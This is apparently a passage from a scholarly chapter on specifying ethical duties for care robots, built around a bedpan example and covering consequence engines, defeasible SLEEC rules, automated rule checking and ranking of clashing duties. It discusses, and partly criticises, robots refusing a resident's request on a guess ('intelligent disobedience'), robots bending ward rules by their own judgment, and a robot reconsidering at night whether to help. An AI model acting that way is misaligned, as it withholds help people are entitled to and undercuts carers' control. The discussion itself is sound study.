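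Welsh (2017) argues in an earlier chapter, *Formalizing Complex Normative Decisions with Predicate Logic and Graph Databases*, that the critical work in reasoning about duties is representing the facts, not making inferences from them. This is why he puts so much effort into drawing graphs. A simple norm needs only an IF/THEN statement. The graphs become useful when duties clash, and for those cases he adds relations that show which state follows when an agent acts.

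A graph for the bedpan, built to his scheme as an illustration and not taken from him, might look like this:

**Classification**
- the woman in the bed → *is* → a patient who cannot leave bed
- the object on the shelf → *is* → a clean bedpan
- her words → *are* → a sign that she needs to relieve herself

**Causation**
- she needs to relieve herself and no pan comes → she holds on → pain
- she holds on → she soils the bed → wet skin → sores
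- she soils the bed → shame
- the robot brings a pan → she uses it → the bed stays dry

**Evaluation**
- pain, sores and shame → *are* → bad for her

This can be written in logic in four lines. Let *p* be the patient and *r* the robot, and let Pan(*p*) mean that the patient gets a pan in time.

1. Needs(*p*) ∧ Bedbound(*p*) ∧ ¬Pan(*p*) → Soils(*p*)
2. Needs(*p*) ∧ Bedbound(*p*) ∧ Pan(*p*) → ¬Soils(*p*)
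3. Soils(*p*) → BadFor(*p*)
4. If an act by *r* would prevent something bad for *p*, and *p* is in *r*'s care, and *r* can do the act, then *r* has a duty to do it.

Lines 1 to 3 together imply that bringing the pan prevents something bad for a bedbound patient in need. Line 4 turns that into a duty:

InCare(*p*, *r*) ∧ Needs(*p*) ∧ Bedbound(*p*) ∧ CanBring(*r*, *p*) → Duty(*r*, bring *p* a pan)

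Welsh calls a duty of this general kind a *reactive duty*, presumably because it arises whenever the facts match its conditions. He expresses such duties in what he calls deontic predicate logic. Many logics of duty use a special operator for "it is obligatory that", but his uses the ordinary logic of properties and relations, so the duty in the formula above is a relation. A weightier duty can override a reactive duty, as it can Ross's prima facie duties.

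Line 4 is the moral principle. Without it, no number of facts about wet sheets would imply a duty. A designer who rejected it could accept the rest of the graph and still leave the robot on its charger.

The derived duty does not mention the patient's request, which is now evidence that she needs to relieve herself. Plucking at the blanket could also be evidence, so the duty now covers the confused patient if the robot can read the signs. Line 4 does not mention a bedpan either, so a commode or a nurse's help will satisfy it if either prevents the same bad things. Read literally, though, it requires the robot to bring the pan, wheel in the commode and call the nurse all at once, so the designers have to add that one sufficient act is enough.

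Substitutes for the bedpan are a worse problem. An incontinence pad also keeps the bed dry, so a robot whose graph contained only the wet bed and the sores could put a pad on a woman who can use a bedpan and tell her to urinate in it. Almost everyone would call that wrong, so it makes a good test case. The graph above is better because it includes shame, but it shows shame only as a result of soiling the bed. The designers also have to add an arrow from using an unneeded pad to shame. A stated reason can be as incomplete as a stated rule, and designers have to test it in the same way.

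### Robots that predict consequences

Welsh's designers write the causal arrows down beforehand, but a robot can also work them out on the spot by simulating what would happen next. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot built to do this. Its *consequence engine* is a simulator inside the control system, with models of the robot, other moving things and their surroundings. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the danger to everyone, from 0 (safe) through 4 (a low-speed collision) to 10 (a fall into a hole).

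In their example a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole.

| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to her. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which keeps her out of the hole. It helps her without being asked, which is one of the behaviors the 52 words could not produce.

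The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One carried the engine, and others with no information about the hole stood in for people. The hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres across, and cameras tracked every robot. A laptop ran the simulator at about 600 times real speed. The engine ran every half second, so each run could simulate about 300 seconds, enough to look ten seconds ahead for about thirty possible actions.

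When alone, the robot always avoided the hole. When one stand-in was heading for the hole, the robot drove across its path every time, triggering the stand-in's collision avoidance. The experimenters then added a second stand-in, equally far from the hole. According to Winfield's counts in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), the robot rescued one stand-in in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. It often had time to save one but started toward it, detected the danger to the other, and turned. Because it made a new decision every half second, it could use up the time it needed to save either.

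Winfield's team deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two stand-ins, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. Predicting consequences led the robot to intervene but did not make it finish a rescue it had started. Even a coin toss would probably have saved more stand-ins, provided the robot then stuck with the result.

The experiment measured how often the engine worked, but it did not show whether the engine always applies its rule correctly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) checked this in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. They rebuilt the engine in under a week and put it in a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of stepping toward the hole at each turn.

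Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the robot had detected that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Of two humans, one never fell and the other fell with a probability of about 72%, mostly because the robot first moved to a far corner near its goal. They attributed the difference from the e-puck results to their own much cruder environment.

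They also tested the engine without any surroundings, giving it four abstract actions and every combination of four bad outcomes for each. If each outcome is either present or absent, there are 65,536 combinations. In all of them, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action did too.

This is impressive for a week's programming, but the proof shows only that the engine follows its order of priorities. Dennis and colleagues say someone else has to decide those priorities. Their engine treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, which they think is too simple for a home, where a person's privacy may compete with the need to report something. A robot could pass this check but fail the Andersons' ethical Turing test, or vice versa, because that test compares the robot's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification,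 Verification and Validation* (2025) reviews both kinds of check.

Later work has mostly refined the design. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, moved the ethical reasoning into a separate layer above the ordinary controls. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) puts a consequence engine into the control system of a robot that handles objects. Handling objects is closer to care tasks such as carrying a bedpan than driving around a virtual hole is. The system represents ethical considerations as a field of changing risk across the robot's possible decisions.

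*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, not the robot's behaviour over time. This weakness matters a good deal on a ward. A robot might compare fetching the bedpan now with fetching it a minute later, find that the delay makes hardly any difference to the patient, and finish wiping a table. If it repeats this comparison every minute, each choice looks fine, but the patient eventually soils the bed. A ten-second forecast would not help, because a full bladder leads to harm much more slowly than a hole does. A written graph like Welsh's can include a consequence half an hour away, so it seems the better tool here.

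Winfield has become less keen on building ethical robots. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he writes that unscrupulous people might tamper with a robot's ethics, and that this risk raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. Stating reasons as consequences leaves a robot open to such tampering, because if it can predict what will hurt someone, a person could make it hurt them on purpose by changing only how it evaluates that outcome.

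### The patient's request and the carer's role

The argument so far has based the duty on what happens to the patient, but one could say instead that the robot must bring the pan because she asked. The care robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) has such a rule, which forbids it to disobey the user's instructions. But it also scores each action for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy, and following instructions earns the highest autonomy score. Another rule requires it to tell a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. That rule applies equally to a vitamin tablet and a heart drug, so any difference in urgency must come from elsewhere, such as the wellbeing score.

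A duty based only on requests would also fail the earlier test in which the robot must take away the patient's used pan without being asked.

The patient's wishes matter in a way that the bedpan graph does not capture. If she is awake, clear-headed and says no, the robot should not push a pan under her, however full her bladder is. The designers need an exception clause for this case, and justifying it only by the distress that forcing her would cause would be strained.

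The carer's role is a stronger competing explanation of the duty. A visitor walking past the bed and the nurse on duty could both spare the patient the same discomfort, but if neither does, most people would blame the nurse far more. Consequences alone don't explain why the duty falls on the nurse, so line 4 of the derivation includes the condition that the patient is in the robot's care. But the role alone doesn't determine what a carer owes the patient. Hospitals and nurses worked that out over time, largely by seeing what happened to patients. Stenseke, in a doctoral thesis on moral machines, argues that developers should start from the human practices in which a machine will work. For a care robot, that would mean asking nurses both what they do and why.

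### Hooker and Kim's rules without intuitions

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, want rules that don't depend on anyone's sense of which outcomes are good. They criticise the Andersons, whose software learns from ethicists' judgements. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient declines a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the machine must decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons score each option for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying gets (0, 1, −2) and staying quiet gets (0, −1, 2). Ethicists favour staying quiet, so the software searches for a principle that yields that answer.

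Hooker and Kim reply that irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and they doubt that professional ethicists do much better. They also think the scores misrepresent autonomy. Suppose a company gives false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the score for violating her autonomy would have to be −10,001 to rule this out, but with one shareholder it would only have to be −2. Yet the company wrongs her just as much in both cases.

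Their alternative starts from the idea that every action has reasons and so has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". For the action to be ethical, the agent must be able to believe rationally that the reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted in the same way. In symbols, agent *a* with reasons C and action A needs

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

where P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe". A shopper who steals a watch because she wants one and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock them up, and she could no longer get away with it. Nobody has to judge that theft is bad for the shopkeeper.

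It is much less clear that the test yields a duty to bring a bedpan. Suppose a robot plans to stay on its charger whenever that is easier than answering a patient. If all care robots did this, patients would suffer, but each robot could still stay on its charger. Hospitals might then scrap the robots, which would defeat the plan, but it would be strange if the duty depended on a hospital's purchasing policy.

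Kant also argued that we should help others because anyone might need help, so nobody can rationally will a world without it. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, and a programmer may well end up in a hospital bed. But the argument then depends on the programmer imagining lying there without a bedpan, which means thinking about consequences.

They are right that a machine needs reasons, and one of their conditions supports stating them. They require a plan to be as general as the agent's real reasoning. In their example, an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for his boss. If he would also use it when late for his children, his real reason is that being on time is important. Similarly, if the designers want the robot to accept a commode or a nurse's arm instead of a bedpan, "she said bedpan" is not their real reason.

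Designers who follow other moral theories also need information about consequences. The robot system built by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) checks a plan against several principles, including utilitarianism, the doctrine of double effect and a rule against doing harm. Of these, only utilitarianism tells an agent to maximise good results, but a robot can't apply a rule against harm without information about what its actions cause.

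In a care robot's specification, "consequence" covers only what happens to people, so a broken rule does not count. Counting "a request goes unanswered" as a bad consequence would turn any duty into a consequence, but only by unfairly stretching the word. *An Investigation into the Formal Representation of Normative Moral Theories*, a doctoral thesis, discusses theories that cannot be recast in this way.

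### One thought too many

In a 1976 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Under some moral theories, he should think both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams said that this gives the man "one thought too many", and that his wife might have hoped the first thought would be enough.

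A patient could make the same complaint. If a nurse brought her a bedpan while thinking that untreated moisture leads to sores and that sores are bad, the patient might fairly feel that the nurse was attending to her skin and not to her.

This is a weaker objection to the robot than it looks, because Williams was writing about motives and a robot has none. World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016) quotes Winfield calling his robot "an ethical zombie", which behaves ethically only because somebody programmed it to. The extra thought is in the specification, where engineers and nurses can argue about it. It would do harm if the robot recited it, so there should be a test that the robot fails if it arrives with the bedpan and announces that it wishes to prevent skin damage. The robot should still give its reasons to a nurse who asks why it left the lunch trays.

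Another worry is that the reasons never end. Soiling the bed is bad because it leads to sores and shame, and sores are bad because they hurt, but someone can still ask why pain is bad. David Hume described a similar chain in 1751. A man says he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he can't give any reason, and Hume thought he didn't need one.

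If the reasons have to stop somewhere, "pain is bad for her" is a more useful place to stop than "bring the bedpan." It also gives the robot a reason to move a pillow, report a blocked drip or fetch a nurse, and it helps with cases nobody has described, while the instruction helps only with bedpans. Few people dispute that pain is bad, either. Shame is a harder place to stop, because patients differ about what shames them.

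### Justifying a rule and justifying an act

A specification can state the consequences that justify a duty without committing the robot to recalculating them every time a patient asks. John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action under it. If a boy asks why the court jailed a certain man yesterday, the answer is that he robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put anyone in jail, the answer is that it protects the public. A utilitarian can therefore have legislators justify punishment by its results while requiring judges to decide by the offence, so a judge may not jail an innocent man because it would do some good.

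The same division suits a ward, where the designers justify the requirement by what happens to patients without it, and the robot then follows it. Otherwise the robot might calculate at three in the morning that it shouldn't bring the bedpan, because a nurse is due in twenty minutes, the mattress has a waterproof cover, and its battery is low. It might be right about that one night, but a patient who can't count on getting the pan will ask too early, stop drinking in the evening, or try to get up by herself.

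Rawls contrasted two views of what a rule is. On the *summary* view, a rule summarizes how past cases have usually turned out, and anyone may set it aside if the present case looks different. On the *practice* view, rules define the activity, so a batter can't ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best on the whole. A requirement built up from test cases begins as a summary, because the cases came first, but once patients rely on it, it has to work more like a practice rule.

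This is in tension with the argument at the start of this section, because a robot that never consults the reason can't judge urgency or accept a commode in place of a pan. The designers can reduce the tension by limiting what the robot may use the reason for. They could write beneath the requirement: *Without help she will be in pain or will soil herself, which can damage her skin and may shame her.* The robot may use that sentence to work out how soon she needs help, what could replace a pan, and whether a silent patient needs help, but not to reconsider whether to help her. Reconsidering can do harm, as the e-puck that changed course every half second shows on a small scale.

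In 1956 the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called it irrational "rule worship" to keep a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. People who care for the elderly sometimes bend rules for a resident's sake, and the preprint *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) aims to give a care robot the same ability. Smart's objection is fair if the robot knows that bending the rule would do more good, but on a ward it usually has only an estimate based on a partial description. Designers who want exceptions to the requirement should therefore describe them in advance.

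## When the duty does not hold

The bedpan requirement has no exceptions yet, so it obliges the robot to bring a pan to any bedbound patient who asks, even one with a broken hip whom the pan could hurt. The requirement can still be useful if the designers treat it as *defeasible*, meaning that it holds unless a stated exception applies. The robot then starts with the duty to bring the pan and drops it if it learns about the hip. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *non-monotonic* because new facts can overturn a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic.

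Ross's prima facie duties, and the reactive duties that Welsh modelled on them, also give way, but only to a weightier competing duty. With an exception clause, the weighing was done when the clause was written, so none is needed at the bedside.

### Eliciting a SLEEC rule

A group at the University of York has a method for finding exceptions. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) use it to turn general principles into SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. These rules cover how the robot should respond to particular conditions it meets while it works, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, and don't set its overall goals.

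Townsend and colleagues' example is a robot that helps someone dress at home. It has cameras, speech recognition and a line to a support team, and it can open and close the curtains. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers work through five stages together:

1. They list the principles that matter for this robot in this place, starting from Ross's duties and adding others from law, professional codes and custom. Here the list includes autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
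2. They find a *proxy* for each principle, something the robot can act on, and match it to what the robot can do. Assent is a proxy for autonomy, for example, and the robot can hear it. They then write preliminary rules, such as: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them.
3. They look for ways in which following a rule could damage another principle. Opening the curtains may expose someone who is half dressed.
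4. They decide which principle matters more in that situation and write an exception. In this case they add "unless the user is undressed", in which case the robot leaves the curtains shut and tells her why.
5. They record how the longer rule affects each principle, and go back to stage 3 with it.

On the second pass, they notice that a user may become very upset if the robot won't obey her, so they add another exception, "unless the user is highly distressed", in which case the robot opens the curtains. They also mention that the robot could safely open the curtains at night with the lights off, which would be one more exception.

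This is close to Beck's cycle, with a concern in place of a failing test, but nobody decides on an expected verdict first. The distress exception is worse as a result. The group was choosing between privacy and distress, so it considered only whether to open the curtains or leave them shut. A carer would probably hand the woman a dressing gown and then open the curtains. With this exception, users may also learn that the robot obeys them once they are upset enough.

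### What "unless" means

To program such a rule, somebody has to settle what "unless" means. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, take the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It implies that she attends if she is not in Rome. It seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add that she may join remotely, and would not be contradicting herself. They therefore define "unless" by the weaker reading, and give "in which case" the job of stating what happens when the exception applies:

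φ unless ψ = (¬ψ → φ)

φ unless ψ, in which case χ = (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

Let *a* mean that the user asks for open curtains, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. Let *o* be the duty to open the curtains, *n* the duty not to, and *s* the duty to explain. The curtain rule becomes:

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

Under this definition, "Bring the pan unless she refuses" removes the duty when she refuses, but it does not forbid the robot to bring the bedpan anyway. To forbid that, the designers have to add "in which case it must not".

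Troquard and colleagues also ran the curtain rule in two logic programming languages, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. Their programs treat any unstated fact as false. The stated fact is "the user is dressed", so if the cameras fail, the program treats her as undressed and the curtains stay shut unless it has a report of distress. A bedpan program built on the fact "this patient has an injury that makes a pan unsafe" would give the pan to an injured patient whose injury nobody had recorded. The designers could instead store the fact that a nurse has cleared a patient to use a pan, and have the robot call a nurse for everybody else. The robot would then make some unnecessary calls for newly admitted patients.

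### Four more bedpan cases

In the next test, the patient asks for a pan but changes her mind before it arrives and waves it away. The robot must not press it on her. It should ask whether she would like a nurse, and if she doesn't seem to understand, it should call one.

Another patient has a broken hip, and lifting her onto an ordinary bedpan could make the injury worse, so the robot must not bring one. But the designers wrote beneath the requirement that a patient left without help will be in pain or soil herself, and that reason still applies. The robot must therefore call a nurse at once, and the nurse can use a flatter pan made for such patients.

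In a third test, the patient's son and his children are at the bedside. The robot should ask them to step outside, without announcing why, and then bring the pan. If the patient says they may stay, or if she can't wait, it should draw the curtain and bring the pan immediately.

Finally, a daughter tells the robot that her mother needs a bedpan. Under the old wording the robot does nothing, because the patient herself has not asked. No exception can repair this, since there is no duty yet for it to limit. The designers have to widen the condition, and the refusal clause then protects a mother whose daughter was wrong. The new requirement reads:

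*If a patient who cannot leave bed asks for a bedpan, by speech or by any other sign, or somebody else asks on her behalf, and the robot can bring one, the robot must bring it to within her reach, in time for her to use it, and when she has finished must take it away and empty it,*

- *unless she has visitors, in which case it must first ask them to step outside,*
  - *unless she says they may stay or she cannot wait, in which case it must draw the curtain and bring the pan at once;*
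- *unless a pan could injure her, in which case it must not bring one and must call a nurse at once;*
- *unless she refuses the pan, in which case it must not bring it and must ask whether she wants a nurse,*
  - *unless she does not seem to understand, in which case it must not bring it and must call a nurse.*

An indented clause is an exception to the clause above it. If several unindented exceptions apply at once, the lowest one on the list overrides the others. Each new request starts the rule again, so a refusal at nine o'clock doesn't stop the robot from bringing a pan at ten. The list leaves out a second patient who asks at the same moment, because her request doesn't cancel the first. The designers need a ranking to handle that case.

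The indentation matters because in Troquard and colleagues' main translation, each "unless" is an exception to the one before it. If the designers had written visitors, injury and refusal as one unbroken chain, the robot would check for an injury only when the patient had visitors, so it would bring a pan to a woman who was alone with a broken hip. Troquard and colleagues also mention a bracketing in which each new exception covers everything before it. The two bracketings give the same answer in every possible curtain case, so you need a case like the woman's to tell which one a programmer has used.

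In logic, let *A* mean that someone has asked, *V* that there are visitors, *M* that they may stay or she can't wait, *I* that a pan could injure her, *R* that she refuses, and *K* that she doesn't seem to understand:

1. A ∧ ¬V ∧ ¬I ∧ ¬R → bring the pan
2. A ∧ V ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬I ∧ ¬R → ask the visitors to leave, then bring the pan
3. A ∧ V ∧ M ∧ ¬I ∧ ¬R → draw the curtain and bring the pan at once
4. A ∧ I ∧ ¬R → do not bring the pan; call a nurse
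5. A ∧ R ∧ ¬K → do not bring the pan; ask whether she wants a nurse
6. A ∧ R ∧ K → do not bring the pan; call a nurse

Once someone has asked, the other five facts can combine in 32 ways. Each combination matches exactly one line of the rule, so the robot always has an instruction and never has contradictory ones.

### Automatic checks

People can check one rule like this by hand, but a care robot may have dozens, written by people from different professions. Feng, Townsend and colleagues automated the checking in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024). Users write rules in a restricted form of English, such as "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed", and a program translates them into logic and searches for faults. The curtain and fall examples below come from this paper.

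| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation the robot cannot obey every rule | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but must not open them for 40 |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would permit nothing new | A 30-minute limit on opening the curtains adds nothing if the robot must signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of signalling |
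| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the robot should be able to do | The robot must call for help within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay with the patient for half an hour |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule while something unacceptable happens | A daughter asks for a pan on her mother's behalf, and the robot stays on its charger |

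To check for insufficiency, people describe an unacceptable event, and the program searches for a sequence of events in which it happens even though the robot breaks no rule. The program prints any such sequence it finds as a diagnosis. If it can prove that none exists, the rules are sufficient to prevent that event. To check for redundancy, the program looks for a sequence that breaks only the suspect rule. The insufficiency check is the most useful of these for ethics, but it covers only the unacceptable events that somebody thought to describe.

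Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, with eight people writing 233 rules. The study reports 62 faults, though a later paper from the same research group gives 40 for the same number of rules. The eight were co-authors of the study, so they may have been more patient with the software than a ward manager would be. The dressing robot's 31 rules had 39 exceptions in total.

Two rules for ALMI, a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments who live at home, illustrate such faults. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) examine them in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case it must not call for four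 minutes.

If a user falls and refuses a call for help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the ban on calling about the fall blocks the call about the fire. The ban also applies to a user who has fainted, because an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would leave her on the floor without calling anyone. Calinescu and colleagues fix the rule by cutting the ban to one minute and applying it only if the user is responsive. The robot must therefore now be able to ask whether she is okay and detect an answer.

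The check for responsiveness is clearly right, but the shorter ban is more doubtful. It removes the conflict with the fire rule by making the user's refusal expire after a minute, even when there is no fire. The designers could have added an exception for fire and otherwise kept her refusal in force. Calinescu and colleagues say their repair is only one way to resolve the conflict, and choosing between repairs is a moral decision that the software can't make.

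They also describe checking a robot's design against its rules. In their example, the design let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker found a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot called for help too late.

Recent tools mostly try to make the results readable, since a checker may report a conflict as a string of events and clock ticks. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows only the readings that bear on a conflict. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all fixed faults faster with it than with the previous version, although some of the gain came from autocomplete. The tool helped less with insufficiency when it listed many possibly relevant rules, because the users had to read them all.

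In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) use a language model to explain each conflict in plain English and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts, including lawyers and ethicists, each had 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules. With the language model, both groups repaired all four, one of them in half the time. Without it, each group repaired only two before time ran out. Both groups worked with the model first, so practice should have favoured the unaided round, but a study of two groups is only weak evidence. The participants also had trouble with the syntax of the suggested rules.

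### Refusing a request, bending a rule

The bedpan rule lets the patient refuse the robot. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) considers when a robot should refuse a resident. In its scenario, Mohammed lives in a care home that bans smoking. He has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses cigarettes. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, but he insists on the bag, and the robot infers that he wants to smoke.

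They call their approach *intelligent disobedience*, after the training that teaches guide dogs to ignore an unsafe command. The robot has fixed objectives, such as residents' health. It works out that Mohammed wants to relax now and plans to do it by smoking. It then checks his plan against the fixed objectives, finds a conflict, and tries to resolve it. It might say that it can't fetch the bag and ask whether he would like to meditate, chew gum or talk to a nurse. A visitor who asked for the same thing might get only a short refusal, because the robot adapts its answer to what it knows about the person.

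Offering an alternative is a good idea, and the bedpan rule also does this by having the robot ask whether the patient wants a nurse. The refusal is harder to defend. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag may contain a phone, and that they have assumed Mohammed puts his health first, when he might prefer to smoke. The robot would be keeping his own bag from him because of a guess. Bringing the bag wouldn't break the home's smoking ban, so a better expected verdict might be that the robot brings it and reminds him that he can't smoke indoors. Paster and colleagues propose testing their approach in a simulation and a video game, but report no results.

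Ramanayake and Nallur's robot can set a rule aside to respect what a resident wants. In their simulations, this protected residents' autonomy better than strict rule-following did, and they report no loss of wellbeing. They have not shown that it would work in a real care home.

To take a new example, suppose a ward keeps robots out of the bays after lights-out so that patients can sleep, and a patient asks for a bedpan at two in the morning. A robot that can bend the rule goes in, while one limited to written exceptions goes in only if somebody thought of this case beforehand. Rule bending therefore handles some situations that nobody foresaw, but the nurses can't look up in advance what the robot will do. A reasonable compromise would be for the designers to list the rules the robot may bend, such as quiet hours, and exclude others, such as the duty to respect a patient's refusal. They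 could then review each time the robot bends a rule and turn it into a test case.

### Exceptions without end

The bedpan rule could keep gaining exceptions. The pan may be cracked, the patient may be about to go into surgery, or a nurse may be halfway through changing the patient's dressing. Townsend and colleagues quote the philosopher John Horty, who observes that nobody has produced a satisfactory rule with all its exceptions built in, and doubts that anyone could learn one. They also cite Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable set of circumstances.

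They accept both points and reply that a rule doesn't have to be complete to be usable, because it has a default at every stage and people can add exceptions as they find them. They would stop when further work no longer increases their confidence in the rule. Four years later, Calinescu and colleagues still list when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem, and ask for formal stopping criteria. Confidence is a weak criterion, because it may stop increasing when a group runs out of ideas. Counting how often a supervised trial on a ward turns up a new exception would be better evidence.

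A general clause such as "unless there is a good reason not to" doesn't help an engineer, who can't build a sensor to detect when it applies. Some philosophers think a moral principle can be complete if it includes such a clause to cover everything that could defeat it, and this may be true of principles.

How much a missing exception matters depends on the default. If the robot brings a pan when it shouldn't, it usually just wastes a trip, so designers can accept a fairly short list of exceptions. In the fall rule, a wrong default could leave someone injured on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling a robot a good outcome if people can't agree on its rules or engineers can't give it the abilities those rules require.

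Another objection is that the robot has to recognise an exception when it meets one. "Refuses", "cannot wait" and "does not seem to understand" all describe somebody's state of mind. Welsh's test cases state these facts, but on a ward the robot would have to infer them. Paster and colleagues say that working out how Mohammed means to relax takes *theory of mind*, the ability to model what other people believe and intend. In 2023 they called reasoning about other people's plans one of the main areas in which natural intelligence still surpassed AI. A robot with a current language model could probably guess from the conversation that Mohammed wants a cigarette, but the guess could be wrong.

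Designers can avoid some of this guessing by having the robot ask. Townsend and colleagues use assent as a proxy for autonomy partly because a robot can hear it. But proxies can mislead. For example, when the user fainted, her silence counted as a refusal under the rule.

Some conditions are also matters of degree. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, write SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A user could then count as somewhat distressed, so the curtain rule would not have to switch at a single point between calm and highly distressed. This helps with borderline cases, but if the camera misreads the user's face, the degree of distress will be wrong too.

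When the robot can't be sure what the patient wants, its designers can still choose which mistake it is more likely to make. If it takes a vague gesture as a request, it may make a wasted trip, but if it ignores a real request, the patient may soil her bed. It should therefore act on quite weak signs that she wants the bedpan. Missing an unclear refusal does little harm, because the requirement has the robot put the pan within her reach, not under her, and she can ignore it.

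## Ranking duties that clash

The bedpan rule doesn't cover the case where two patients ask at once and the robot can reach only one in time. An exception clause would have to read "unless another patient needs a pan more", and the designers would still have to define "more". They could settle each clash separately, but the dressing robot's 31 rules alone make 465 pairs. Most of those pairs never clash, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will.

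The alternative is a general ranking of duties. People can write one down in advance, as Welsh did, or have a machine work one out from cases, as the Andersons did.

### Welsh's six tiers

Two of Welsh's reactive duties can easily arise together. His program then calculates, outside the logic, which action "is better than" the other, a relation Welsh writes as ≻. He calls this step deliberative, and its result is the robot's duty all things considered. Because the ranking is outside the logic, designers can change it without rewriting the rules that produce the duties.

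Welsh ranks actions by *tiered utility*, which combines lexical priority with moral force. Under *lexical priority*, any claim of a higher kind beats every claim of a lower kind, whatever their size, just as every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B in a dictionary. *Moral force* is a simple, approximate measure of how much good or harm is at stake. Welsh names six tiers, presumably from highest to lowest. The ward examples are not his.

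| Tier | A claim a robot might meet on a ward |
|---|---|
| Fairness | One patient should not always be the one who waits |
| Autonomy | A patient says no to a wash |
| Basic physical needs | A patient needs a bedpan |
| Basic social needs | A patient has had no visitor all week |
| Exploration | A patient wants to learn to use a tablet |
| Wants | A patient would like a different television channel |

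The simplest way to combine the two ideas is to work down the tiers. Let Fₖ(*a*) be the total moral force of what action *a* does for people in tier *k*. Then

*a* ≻ *b* if Fₖ(*a*) > Fₖ(*b*) at the highest tier *k* where the two differ.

Lower tiers count only when the higher ones are level. The three clashes below use this rule, and all their numbers are illustrative.

### A bedpan against a television

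A patient who cannot leave bed asks for a bedpan. At the same moment, some residents in the dayroom ask the robot to find the remote control because a football match is about to start. The robot has time for only one request.

Jeremy Bentham's arithmetic is the obvious way to compare them, and the Andersons once wrote a program that does it. For each person, the program multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 to −2, by its duration and its probability, and then adds up the results. If the patient has an 80% chance of lying in a wet bed for 60 minutes, at an intensity of −2, the total is −2 × 60 × 0.8 = −96. Each viewer is certain to miss ten minutes of the match at an intensity of −1, which comes to −10. The robot therefore brings the pan if there are nine viewers, whose total is −90, but looks for the remote if there are ten, whose total is −100.

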